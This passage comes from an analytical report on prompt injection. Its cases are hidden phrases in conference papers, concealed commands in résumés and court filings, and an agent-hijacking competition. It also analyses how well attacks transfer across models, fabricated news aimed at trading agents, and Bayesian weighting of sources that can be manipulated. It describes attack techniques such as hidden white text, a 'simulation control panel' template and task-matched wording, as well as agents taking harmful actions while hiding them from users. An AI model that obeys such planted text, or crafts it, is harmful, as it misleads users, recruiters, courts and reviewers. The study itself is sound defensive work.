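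Missed cases are much more likely because reviewers knew about the method for almost the whole review period and could remove the instruction or edit out the phrases. In tests before the submission deadline, most models included the phrases more than 80% of the time, compared with 1.6% in Khodayari and colleagues' trials of instructions from real web pages. The difference is probably because adding a phrase is compatible with writing a review, whereas following most of the web instructions meant abandoning the assigned task. If developers train models to ignore all hidden instructions, both the attacks and the markers will stop working.

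NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in its 2026 papers to catch AI-written reviews. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports several complaints but doesn't say how many cases there were. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, converts papers to Word to review them, which made some of the instructions visible. He assumed that the authors had planted them and rejected the first paper, but reversed his decision when he found instructions in a second. He also objects that such a trap treats reviewers as suspects. The organisers say they have told reviewers who notice the text not to penalise papers for it, but a reviewer who never asks may still do so.

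Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. If the phrases were also the same in every paper, the ICML calculation wouldn't apply, because its low error rate depends on choosing the phrases at random. One of the NeurIPS phrases was "The claims of the paper", which many people would write unprompted. Atito thinks that such traps don't address the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, says researchers there gave it "overwhelming support".

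Other conferences have required disclosure of AI use or run AI reviews themselves. ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models for its 2026 conference. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave every paper at its 2026 conference an AI-written review, without a score, in addition to the human reviews. Authors who submit to a conference that does this know that an AI will read their paper.

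### Hidden keywords in job applications

Many employers use software to sort applications before a recruiter reads them. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruiting-software company hireEZ. The study's detector looked for text that was tiny, nearly invisible against its background or absent from the displayed page. A language model then judged whether each passage was an attempt to manipulate screening.

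The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. In 90.5% of the flagged résumés in one collection and 95.7% in the other, the hidden text was only professional content, such as lists of skills. Commands to an AI system therefore appeared in about one résumé in 900 in one collection and one in 2,500 in the other.

Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, probably to target ordinary keyword search. In the collection that goes back to that year, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. The researchers suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they had no direct evidence of applicants' reasons.

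They call their 1% estimate a conservative lower bound, but this is doubtful because their own manual checks found that about 14% of the flagged résumés were false alarms. To look for missed cases, they examined 100 résumés that two detectors had both passed, and found nothing hidden. But a sample of 100 could easily contain no cases even if 2% of the 61,151 résumés in that group had hidden text, which would be more than 1,200 missed cases. The true rate could be a little lower than 1% or a good deal higher.

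According to Entrepreneur, the hiring platform Greenhouse found hidden white text in 1% of résumés over half a year, while the staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 10% of those it scans with AI. In a Greenhouse survey reported by Fortune (2025), 41% of American job seekers said they had used hidden text or prompt injections. To match the 1% rate, they would have to do so in only about one application in 40. It seems more likely that many respondents thought the question included ordinary résumé tailoring.

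### What a planted sentence does to a ranking

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. One applicant's résumé contained either a sentence of unsupported praise or a command to rate that person above the others. All ten applicants had five years of experience in one test, while five of them had ten years of experience in another.

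| Average places gained | Praise | Command |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ten equal applicants | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, less experienced applicant in a mixed group | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ten equal applicants | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, less experienced applicant in a mixed group | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Equal applicants start at an average rank of 5.5, so the average gain can't exceed 4.5 places. DeepSeek's gains of more than four places mean the planted sentence usually put the applicant at or near the top.

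The paper concludes that the attack is less effective when applicants differ in quality, and that weaker applicants only occasionally overtake stronger ones. That fits the results for praise but not DeepSeek's response to the command. The average rank of the five less experienced applicants is eighth at worst, so a gain of 6.5 places puts the one with the command first or second, ahead of nearly all the applicants with twice the experience.

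The benefit shrinks as more applicants use the trick, and some of this is simple arithmetic. If *k* of ten equal applicants add the text and take the top *k* places, then on average

gain for each of them = 5 − *k* ÷ 2

loss for each of the others = *k* ÷ 2

An applicant who is the only one to manipulate the screening gains 4.5 places. When eight do it, the gain is only one place, but the two honest applicants each drop four. Baxi and colleagues describe screening as more resilient when manipulation is widespread, which is true only in the sense that the manipulators gain less. Applicants, like the kettle sellers competing for recommendations, have a reason to join in even when most of the benefit has gone.

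Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested more kinds of planted text on real LinkedIn profiles and job adverts. The model labelled each person as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack counted as a success if it improved the label. Some types of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

None of these experiments measured whether anyone got an interview. Entrepreneur reports that some job seekers credit hidden text with their success, but they can't know what would have happened without it. Hidden text can also hurt an applicant's chances. The Star (2025) describes a recruiter who found a hidden command by turning all the text in a résumé black, and says some recruiters automatically reject anyone who hides text this way.

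### A failed attempt in a Connecticut court

In July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a lawsuit against New York Bariatric Group, filed a motion containing tiny white text. The text told any AI system that might read it to agree with the filing and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling against him as a mistake to correct. According to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), Judge Walter Spader noticed odd stretches of white space while reading the filings on paper.

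The judge ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. Elliott hid more messages in later filings, including one on the morning of the hearing, though these were jokes. He told the court that the original instructions were an audit of whether anyone was really reading his motions, and that he had continued for fun. This excuse has the same flaw as the authors' trap, because it doesn't explain why he asked for a result in his favour when asking for a harmless telltale phrase would have tested for AI.

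The court didn't use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect on any ruling. In *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, Berman (2026) quotes the judge's holding that "The wrong lies in the attempt". The judge compared the hidden text to a private message to the court that the other side can't see or answer. Elliott had been free to address AI tools in plain words, and the judge took Elliott's decision to hide the message as evidence of malicious purpose.

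Spader let the lawsuit continue and imposed no fine, but Elliott must now file everything in person, on paper. Paper filing should also stop hidden white text from working, because a scan of a printed page is an image, and in Keuper's tests a program reading an image of the page missed white text. Harris Beach Murtha's account, however, says that optical character recognition picks up every character whatever its colour.

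Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026) describes a Brazilian case in which a hidden command told any AI tool to prepare a superficial defence and leave the supporting documents unchallenged. The command would have helped only if the opposing lawyers had used AI to draft their reply. The labour court imposed a penalty of 10% of the claim's value. The OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) reports a second Brazilian case, in which a labour court's own AI tool flagged the hidden text and the lawyer was fined.

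### Intent, concealment and effect

The Connecticut court punished an attempt that it knew had failed. Most of these cases would be impossible to pursue if they required proof of an effect, because someone would have to show what the same reader would have decided about a copy without the inserted text. Lin calls hidden requests in manuscripts a questionable research practice whatever the author's motive, but suggests that institutions could judge a case more severely if the author clearly meant to deceive and the deception materially affected an editorial decision.

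Recruiters can easily apply a rule that rejects any résumé with hidden text, whatever it says, but the rule catches some innocent people. When Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of résumés that only their main detector had flagged, 40% were false alarms, typically decorative text, leftover watermarks or unusual headers. Templates and file converters can add these without the applicant's knowledge. Intent matters in such cases, and the wording of the hidden text is usually the best evidence of it.

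The ICML organisers hid text themselves, so concealment can't be the whole offence there. They punished reviewers for breaking a promise, and said explicitly that they were not judging anyone's intentions or the quality of the reviews. Their hidden markers are easier to defend than the authors' hidden text because the instruction was to include two arbitrary phrases, which favoured no paper. But the penalty also fell on co-authors who may have known nothing about the review. They lost their place at the conference, while Elliott lost only his access to online filing, even though he kept hiding text after a judge had told him to stop.

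## How far an attack on one reader works on another

To measure how far attacks transfer from one automated reader to another, researchers take the attacks that worked on reader A and replay them on reader B. The share that work again is the transfer rate:

transfer rate from A to B = attacks that worked on both ÷ attacks that worked on A

Suppose the Ostrell's seller tries 1,000 versions of a planted line on two shopping assistants. Fifty versions work on assistant A, 100 work on assistant B, and 40 work on both. B's ordinary success rate is 10%, but the transfer rate from A to B is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The transfer rate leaves out the 950 versions that failed on A, nearly all of which also failed on B. If success on A were unrelated to success on B, only about five of the 50 would have worked on B, and the transfer rate would also have been 10%. A transfer rate of 80% is therefore hard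 to interpret without B's ordinary success rate.

### A competition and its replays

Much of the evidence on AI agents comes from a three-week public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI held with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models by planting instructions in emails, web pages, code and other material. An attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read, and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user.

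About 3% of the attempts in the competition succeeded, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and replayed them. Opus's rate rose to 2.5% and Gemini's to 45%, mostly because the replay left out the failed attempts. The competition rates also count every rough draft a participant tried.

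The replays included attacks that had already succeeded against the model being tested. Opus had 44 of these, and at least half worked again, so they account for at least 22 of its roughly 67 failures. Without those 44 attacks, its failure rate would be at most 1.7%.

| Model the attacks had beaten | Attacks replayed | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44% to 81% |
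| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

### Why the transfer looks one-sided

Attacks that worked on the strongest model usually worked on the others too, but those that worked on a weak model rarely worked on the strongest. Dziemian and colleagues suggest attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions. CAISI, the American government institute involved, also says in its summary, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, that the attacks that worked on the most models may exploit weaknesses the models share.

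Much of the pattern has a simpler explanation, which is that an attack good enough to beat a hard target will usually beat an easier one. Some of the asymmetry also follows from arithmetic alone, which is easiest to see in a smaller study where every model faced the same attacks.

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, gave six agents the same 630 combinations of task and planted text on copies of popular websites. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. GPT-5 did so 80 times and DeepSeek-R1 did so 273 times. The transfer rate was 88.8% from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 and 26.0% in the other direction, yet both figures describe the same 71 attacks, divided first by 80 and then by 273. When two models face the same attacks,

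(transfer from A to B) ÷ (transfer from B to A) = successes on B ÷ successes on A

so the model with fewer successes always looks like the better source. Compared with the ordinary rates, the two directions are equal. DeepSeek-R1's rate roughly doubles, from 43% to 88.8%, and so does GPT-5's, from 13% to 26.0%. The overlap itself is real, since chance alone would have produced about 35 shared successes instead of 71.

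Attacks that beat Llama 4 Maverick transferred 70% of the time on average, about as often as attacks that beat Claude Sonnet 3.7. This makes it harder to credit strong safety training for the high transfer rates. But Llama completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks, so many attacks on it may have failed because the agent lost track of its task.

The competition's figure of 0% shows only that attacks on Qwen3 VL were not much better than average against Opus. At Opus's ordinary rate of 0.5%, 276 average attempts would produce one or two successes, and about a quarter of the time they would produce none. An attack can still beat both models, since at least 19 of the 44 attacks that beat Opus also worked on Qwen.

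Korgul and colleagues advise that an attacker can develop attacks on the strongest agent and expect them to work on weaker ones. That fits the numbers, but breaking the strongest agent takes many more attempts. Competitors needed about 200 attempts for each success against Opus, compared with about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What the replays leave uncertain

The researchers replayed each attack only once per model, and many failed when rerun on the model they had originally beaten. An attack's success rate on another model should therefore be compared with its rerun success rate on the original model, rather than with 100%. If an attack works half the time on both models, it transfers perfectly.

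Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which would inflate the transfer rates. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so their habits may have shaped the results. The attackers also had unusual advantages, since they could read the conversation leading up to the attack and the organisers asked vendors to turn off their safety filters. Most models ran without extended reasoning, which may have raised the success rate. On Kimi K2, replayed attacks succeeded 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it.

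The competition's models date from 2025, and newer ones are often more robust. Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers added for the replays, failed 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The replays included 344 attacks that had already beaten the older model, but even if all of them had worked again, its failure rate on the rest would still be about 37%. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes later results from a prompt-injection benchmark. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol, rising to 2.0% and 20.0% within 15 attempts. These rates don't show whether an attack that beats one of these models would beat the other.

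Attacks still transfer to newer models. *SEAL* (2026) describes triggers that make an agent follow malicious text in the tools it uses. Triggers developed on small open models also worked on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. Those developed on Qwen models transferred well to Llama models, but transfer from Llama to Qwen was weaker. The paper suggests that attacks developed on a more resistant model transfer better, though the Llama models were also easier to attack in general.

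### The same false news on other models

The trading experiments provide the best tests of whether fabricated evidence that works on one model also works on others. Wang and Saxena took the 12 news items that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini and gave them to agents built on four models from three companies. They tried each item both with the adversarial label at the end of the news and as an ordinary headline at the top.

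| Model | Decisions changed, labelled item | Decisions changed, ordinary headline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have seemed immune to the false news if only the labelled test had been run. The label marked which item to distrust, a warning no real attacker would give. The item's position also changed between the tests, so Wang and Saxena attribute the difference in results to the whole presentation rather than to the label alone. The labelled test is a poor way to find out whether false news that sways one model also sways another, though it could reasonably be used to test whether a model heeds warnings.

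The 46% to 72% range also comes from a selected set of texts. The researchers didn't run the weaker news items on the other three models, so there is no ordinary rate for comparison. Two of those models changed their decisions more often than the model the items were chosen for, which may mean they change decisions more easily whatever the news.

The researchers also tried five of their strongest texts, with the adversarial label, on larger OpenAI models:

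| Planted text | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single false fact (two texts) | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Claimed change in sentiment | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Fake indicator panel | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Several supposed sources | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| Average of the five texts | 65% | 44% | 45% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 have almost the same average but different weaknesses. The fake panel never changed GPT-4o's decision but was the most effective text against GPT-5. An attacker who knew only the averages would wrongly expect the two models to respond alike.

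GPT-5's 45% is less certain than the other two averages. Its randomness setting can't be changed, so its decisions can vary even without an attack, and the researchers used the majority decision from three attack-free runs as the baseline. No single false fact changed its decision on the two stocks where it had planned no trade. This may reflect scepticism, or an agent with no shares may have had no reason to act on bad news.

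### Another company, request or page

An attack that works on every model can still fail when one detail of the setting changes. Wang and Saxena showed false news about Apple, Tesla or Amazon to an agent trading one of six other companies, without changing the company name in the news. The false news changed only 7% of decisions, or about 26 of 378.

Of those 26, twenty involved Nvidia and the other six were Amazon news shown to an agent trading Google. The paper suggests that the agent treated news about related companies as relevant, which would be sensible in moderation. But news about all three companies changed its Nvidia trades, so the Nvidia decision may just have been close. In the other 14 pairings, the false news had no effect. An attacker would therefore need to write a separate post for each company, though replacing a name takes little effort.

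Small wording changes also made attacks succeed more often in the website tests. Korgul and colleagues changed at most a fifth of the planted text so that it mentioned the agent's task, for example by promising access to "the meeting details" instead of "the content". Successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 on a calendar task and from 14 to 35 on a food-delivery task. The researchers chose the two most vulnerable tasks, so the effect may be smaller on other tasks.

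AI search was similarly sensitive to wording. Nestaas and colleagues tested a planted line that called one product the best camera to buy. When a user asked for the best camera, the answer mentioned only that product 36% of the time. With lines that matched the request less closely, the figure was between 0% and 9%.

Optimised nonsense strings can be even more fragile. Kumar and Lakkaraju tuned a string to promote an $89 coffee machine that usually came second in a model's recommendations. When they shuffled the product list, the string was about as likely to lower the machine's rank as to raise it. Tuning the string on shuffled lists helped, as it did for the $199 machine, so an attacker who expects the setting to vary can prepare for it.

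*Learning to Inject* (2026) distinguishes attacks reused for the same goal across different user requests from attacks reused for new goals as well as new requests. The second kind is more convenient for an attacker but interferes more with the agent's real task, which could give the attack away.

The type and position of the page element also matter. In a controlled test on one email task, Korgul and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 clicked planted buttons 46% of the time and planted links 6% of the time. When the user hadn't said where to look on their copy of LinkedIn, text planted in a profile's "About" section succeeded 52% of the time with three open models, compared with 4% for text planted in a random post.

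The agents in these tests did about equally well, and were about equally easy to mislead, whether they were given screenshots, HTML or the accessibility tree (an outline of the page that browsers provide for screen readers). This seems to conflict with the summarisation trials described earlier, in which models followed hidden instructions more often in plain text. The results probably differ because the planted buttons and links in the agent tests were visible, so the markup contained no sign of hidden text for a model to notice.

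### Classifiers and search products

Transfer would especially help a seller who can't query a shop's review classifier or see its internals. The seller could search for word swaps or trigger phrases on a similar classifier and hope they carry over, as some of Wallace and colleagues' trigger phrases did.

Rizvani and colleagues altered headlines in ways that needed no tuning to a particular model, so their study tests how widely a simple edit works. The hidden phrase worked more consistently across models than the letter swaps, which had little effect on o3. But the study reports a separate success rate for each model, not how many headlines misled both models in each pair, which is needed to calculate a transfer rate.

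Nestaas and colleagues tested the same planted claim, that GitHub was the only reliable source about their laboratory, on Bing Copilot and Perplexity. The claim appeared in the answer in all five Bing Copilot runs and in the 23 Perplexity runs described earlier. In another seven Perplexity runs the model never read the page, so the claim appeared in 77% of Perplexity runs overall.

The side effects differed between models. In Perplexity, GPT-4o never cited the laboratory's official website after reading the planted text. Claude 3 Opus cited it in five of seven runs, but in four of those it warned that the site was untrustworthy. An attack placed on a different site from the one it promoted succeeded more often in Perplexity than in Bing. These tests show that one text could work on several products at once, but the products have since changed, so it may not work today.

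### Shared training or shared cues

Attacks may transfer because models trained on similar data learn similar things. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier work on image classifiers, which found that different models tend to learn the same "non-robust features", patterns that help a model predict the labels in its training data but that a small edit can change. Similarly, two review classifiers trained on the same complaints could learn the same accidental link between a phrase and a low rating, and adding that phrase to a review would then mislead both.

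A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to break its safety rules, can also work on models it wasn't written for. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) attributes this to similarities in how models represent text internally. But *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues that attacks transfer when they change a model's input, but not when they change its internal representations directly. Both could be right if models learn similar distinctions but encode them in different numbers.

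The other explanation is that models rely on the same cues, regardless of their internals. For example, any trader who believes a report of a chief executive's arrest has a reason to sell. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) explains its attacks on agent skills this way. Agent skills are files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular job, and the attacks made a harmful step look like a requirement of that job. They transferred between models 79% to 97% of the time, but these figures are raised by the researchers' choice to test only attacks that had already worked on the source model. *SEAL* also found that triggers using structural patterns transferred more widely than those relying on how a model reacts to contradictions.

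The most widely successful template in the competition described the agent as being in a simulation with a control panel. One participant wrote all 63 versions, which differed only slightly and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The models seem to respond to a shared cue, since the template imitates text with authority over the agent. Shared training could equally explain the template's success, because models learn from similar examples which kinds of text to obey.

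If shared training were the main reason attacks transfer, they should transfer best between models from the same company. Sonnet 4.5's attacks fit this, since they were the only ones from another model to beat Opus 4.5 more than 10% of the time. But Sonnet was also among the strongest models, so its attacks may simply have been better. GPT-4o and GPT-5, which also come from the same company, responded very differently to the fake indicator panel.

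Shared cues seem the better explanation for plausible news and official-looking commands, because a reader with quite different training could respond to them the same way. Shared training is a more convincing explanation for nonsense strings, which give a sensible reader no reason to do anything. This suggests that switching to another company's model would help more against nonsense strings than against well-written lies.

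### Text meant for a different kind of reader

Most experiments that replay an attack keep the program's job the same and change the model. There is less evidence about text that reaches a program with a different job, though some experiments include this by accident. Commands to misuse tools changed 6.7% of the decisions made by Wang and Saxena's trading agent even though it didn't have those tools, apparently because some of the text read like market news. Misdirected text may therefore have effects unrelated to what its author intended.

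Commands in general worked much less often on Wang and Saxena's trading agent than on general-purpose models. The commands they gave the agent succeeded 14% of the time, while in earlier work they cite, commands to ignore previous instructions succeeded at least 90% of the time on general-purpose models. The instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected from the web, many of them meant for scrapers, also had little effect on models asked to summarise a page.

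Some attacks depend on people and programs reading the same text differently. The word swaps in film reviews, for example, changed human judges' labels at most 8% of the time, and ordinary disagreement between judges could account for some of that. Fabricated news, by contrast, may mislead a person for the same reasons it misleads a program.

Persuasion techniques that work on people can also work on programs. Korgul and colleagues based their planted texts on seven principles from a well-known book on influencing people. Claims that others had already complied worked in about 32% of runs, while appeals to a shared identity worked in about 18%. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether the principles would rank the same way with people.

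Text meant for programs can also influence people in unexpected ways. A hidden instruction intended to affect only AI-written reviews briefly led a NeurIPS reviewer to reject a paper.

None of these studies tested the same text on a word list, a neural classifier, a language model, an agent and people. Fabricated news would be a good text to start with, since it contains no command that only some of those readers could follow.

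## How much weight to give a source that may be writing for machines

A well-written lie can work on models from several companies, so switching models is a weak defence. The reader still has to decide how much each report should change its estimate of what is true. If it knows how often a source is wrong, the reader can use Bayes' rule to work this out. This is harder when the source can adapt to whatever the reader trusts.

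### How often a false report would appear

Suppose a trader thinks there is a 1% chance that police have arrested a certain chief executive, then sees a post reporting the arrest. If the arrest happened, such a post would appear 80% of the time. The trader also needs *f*, the chance that the post would appear if there had been no arrest. Then

*P*(arrest, given the post) = (0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × *f*)

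The probability of an arrest rises to 62% if *f* is 0.5%, but only to 14% if *f* is 5%. The post could be worded identically in both cases, so a program can't determine from the wording alone which figure is right.

Odds make it easier to add further reports. At the higher rate of false reports, the post is 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16 times as likely to appear if the arrest happened as if it didn't. It changes the odds from 1:99 to 16:99, which is the same 14%. A second post of the same quality from an independent source multiplies the odds by 16 again, to 256:99, or 72%.

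A copy of the first post adds no evidence, because it would follow the first post whether or not the arrest happened. Many real sources are partly independent. If the second account blindly repeats the first half the time and otherwise reports independently, its post raises the probability from 14% to only 22%. Silence is also evidence. If the trader puts the probability at 62%, and an equally reliable outlet has had time to report the arrest but hasn't, the probability falls to about 25%.

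Estimating *f* is the hard part in practice. Fabricators choose claims that readers will act on, so an account's false-report rate is probably higher for posts about overnight arrests than for its posts in general. Fabricators can also supply whatever the reader treats as a sign of reliability, such as the named source that Wang and Saxena's trading agent seemed to require before acting.

### A source that adapts to the reader

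Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much weight a reader should give to evidence that its authors can manipulate. One of their examples is a search engine meant to rank websites by quality using only their text and metadata, which some owners are more able or willing to manipulate than others.

In a simple version of the model, the reader sees a signal

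*x* = *t* + *b* × *g*

where *t* is the truth, *g* is the writer's tendency to game the system, and *b* is the weight the reader gives to the signal. Writers game more when the signal counts for more. The truth and the gaming tendency are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The reader's estimate is *b* × *x*, plus a constant that corrects for the average amount of gaming. Subtracting the truth from this estimate and squaring the result gives an average error of

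(1 − *b*)² + *b*⁴

The first term is the cost of giving the truth too little weight, and the second is the cost of letting gaming through.

A naive reader studies data from before writers began gaming the signal, finds that the signal *x* equals the truth *t*, and sets the weight *b* to 1. A more careful reader keeps re-estimating the weight as writers adapt. When writers are responding to a weight of *b*, the best weight is the share of the signal's variance that comes from the truth, which is 1 ÷ (1 + *b*²). The process settles when this equals *b*, so *b* + *b*³ = 1 and *b* is about 0.68.

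A reader who can commit to a weight in advance can do better by choosing the *b* that minimises the error above, taking the writers' response into account. This *b* satisfies 2*b*³ + *b* = 1, so it is about 0.59.

| Reader's approach | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the signal | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trust it as if nobody gamed | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keep re-estimating the weight | 0.68 | 0.32 |
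| Commit to a weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Committing to a lower weight helps because 0.68 is already the best weight for the gaming it produces. A small reduction from there loses almost no information, but it gives every writer less reason to game. Frankel and Kartik describe this as a first-order gain for a second-order loss.

The lower weight is hard to stick to. Once writers have adjusted to a weight of 0.59, the signal is cleaner and the best weight is 0.74. Switching would cut the error to 0.26, but only until writers noticed. If the reader kept re-estimating, the weight would return to 0.68 and the error to 0.32.

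Exaggeration does damage because writers differ in how much they exaggerate. If every kettle seller exaggerated by the same amount, the reader could subtract it and recover the exact truth. When gaming gets easier, these differences grow. If new writing tools made gaming three times as easy for everyone, the best committed weight would fall to one-third and the error would rise to 0.56, even if the reader responded perfectly.

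Commitment also helps only a reader important enough to affect how people write. A dominant search engine may qualify, but one hedge fund among hundreds can't change how companies word their annual reports, so it gains nothing from using a weight of 0.59. Frankel and Kartik suggest that the higher weight describes what happens in a competitive market. Their result can reverse if the reader values skill at gaming, as an employer might when hiring an advertising copywriter.

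### Thresholds and missing proof

Computer scientists study a related problem called strategic classification, in which people change their data to get a better label. Suppose a shop wants to promote kettles that score at least 70, and every seller can inflate a score by up to five points. Raising the cutoff to 75 limits promotion to kettles whose true score is at least 70, but an honest seller with a 72 then has to cheat to qualify. If some sellers can add ten points and others none, no single cutoff selects the right kettles, and the shop promotes some because their sellers are better at inflating scores.

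Frankel and Kartik cite work by Braverman and Garg arguing that some randomness in such decisions can improve accuracy and reduce spending on manipulation. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) gives another reason to put less weight on a feature that people can game. Even if people game that feature just as much, they have to compete harder on the features that matter, where better candidates have an advantage.

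Disclosure theory assumes that sellers can stay silent but can't lie. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the classic results in 1981. Suppose kettle sellers can prove how long their lid seals last, and buyers assume that a silent seller's seal is average. Every seller with a better-than-average seal then has a reason to publish the proof. That lowers the average among the silent sellers, so the best of them publish too, and so on until only the seller with the worst seal has nothing to gain by publishing. A sceptical buyer can therefore treat silence as a sign of a poor seal.

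This would help with the Ostrell page, whose owner can optimise every sentence without mentioning that the seal wears out within a year. It would also help with the invented laboratory test, because a seller with a real test could easily link to the laboratory's report. But the argument depends on proof being easy to provide and on the reader knowing that the seller has the information. Neither condition holds for a report of an overnight arrest. Wang and Saxena point out that the first true report of an event usually has no signed confirmation either.

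### Three policies for a page with machine-only text

Suppose a shopping assistant finds a machine-only line on the Ostrell page telling AI systems to recommend the kettle. The visible text says the kettle is one of the safest on sale. The assistant could ignore the command and judge the safety claim as usual. It could discount everything on the page, on the grounds that someone who hides commands is more likely to make false claims. Or it could treat the hidden line as evidence that the kettle itself is worse.

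This example uses invented numbers to show how much these policies differ. Before reading the page, the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that the kettle is among the safest. Ordinary sellers make this claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% when it is false. Sellers who hide commands make it 60% of the time when it is false. The penalty also assumes hidden commands are twice as common on the pages of less safe kettles.

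| Policy | Chance that the kettle is among the safest |
|---|---|
| Ignore the command, judge the claim | 50% |
| Discount the whole page | 25% |
| Count the command against the kettle | 14% |

Discounting the page can only bring the assistant back towards the 20% it started with, but counting the command against the kettle can lead the assistant to rate the kettle lower than if the page didn't exist.

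That makes the penalty useful to a rival. If anyone can leave a review on the page, a rival can hide a command in one and cut the Ostrell's chance from 50% to 14%. The command can even praise the Ostrell, so a line that favours a product may not come from its seller. Rivals would probably target the kettles that worry them most, which may be the good ones. Hidden commands could then become more common on good kettles' pages. An assistant that learned this would have to count them in a kettle's favour, and sellers would soon start planting them on their own pages again.

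In an experiment by Nestaas and colleagues, a planted line about which source to trust unintentionally led Claude 3 Opus to warn users about the laboratory's genuine website. Discounting a whole page because it contains such text gives a rival less power than penalizing it does, but a rival can still plant text there to make the page's true claims count for less.

Defensive instructions are a problem for both of the harsher policies. In Khodayari and colleagues' count, instructions protecting a site's data outnumbered promotional ones by more than two to one. A newspaper's hidden line telling scrapers to go away has nothing to do with the accuracy of its reporting. An assistant that discounted every page with hidden text would lose some careful sources, and it might rely more on sites that welcome AI readers in order to influence them.

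The case for a penalty is stronger as a deterrent than as a way of estimating quality. Suppose a hidden command gains the seller *G* if the assistant misses it and costs the seller *L* if the assistant finds it, which happens with probability *d*. Hiding the command pays when

(1 − *d*) × *G* > *d* × *L*

If assistants find one command in five, the penalty has to be at least four times the possible gain to discourage a seller. Ignoring commands imposes no penalty, so it deters people only if models do it so reliably that the possible gain, *G*, is close to zero. But a penalty deters only if it falls on the person who planted the text. This is much easier to ensure for a court filing than for a web page with public comments, and even a job applicant may have unknowingly copied hidden text from a template.

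The best default is to ignore a source's commands to AI readers but still evaluate its claims. An assistant has good reason to discount a page's other claims when hidden text promotes the page's own product and sits somewhere only the site's operator could have put it, such as a server header. It should also distrust factual claims that appear only in text meant for machines, because shoppers can't see them and complain. A document should be penalized only if its author is known and someone has checked how the text got there.

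### What models find convincing

Early evidence suggested that language models were little influenced by the features people use to judge a text. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pairs of real web passages that disagreed on a question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and recorded which passage each answer followed. Adding scientific references or rewriting a passage in a neutral tone had little effect or made it less convincing. A passage was much more convincing if it began by naming the question it was about.

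That test showed which kinds of wording persuaded older models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4. It can't show whether they would have trusted a government website over a blog, because the researchers removed web addresses and publication dates and told the models to use only the text provided.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how the source of a claim affects which answer 13 open models favour. They took fictional people, buildings and companies from an existing dataset and changed one fact about each, such as a date of birth. They gave the models the original and altered versions as two conflicting tables, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources. The models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social-media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger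 circulations and accounts with more followers, both of which a fabricator can claim or buy.

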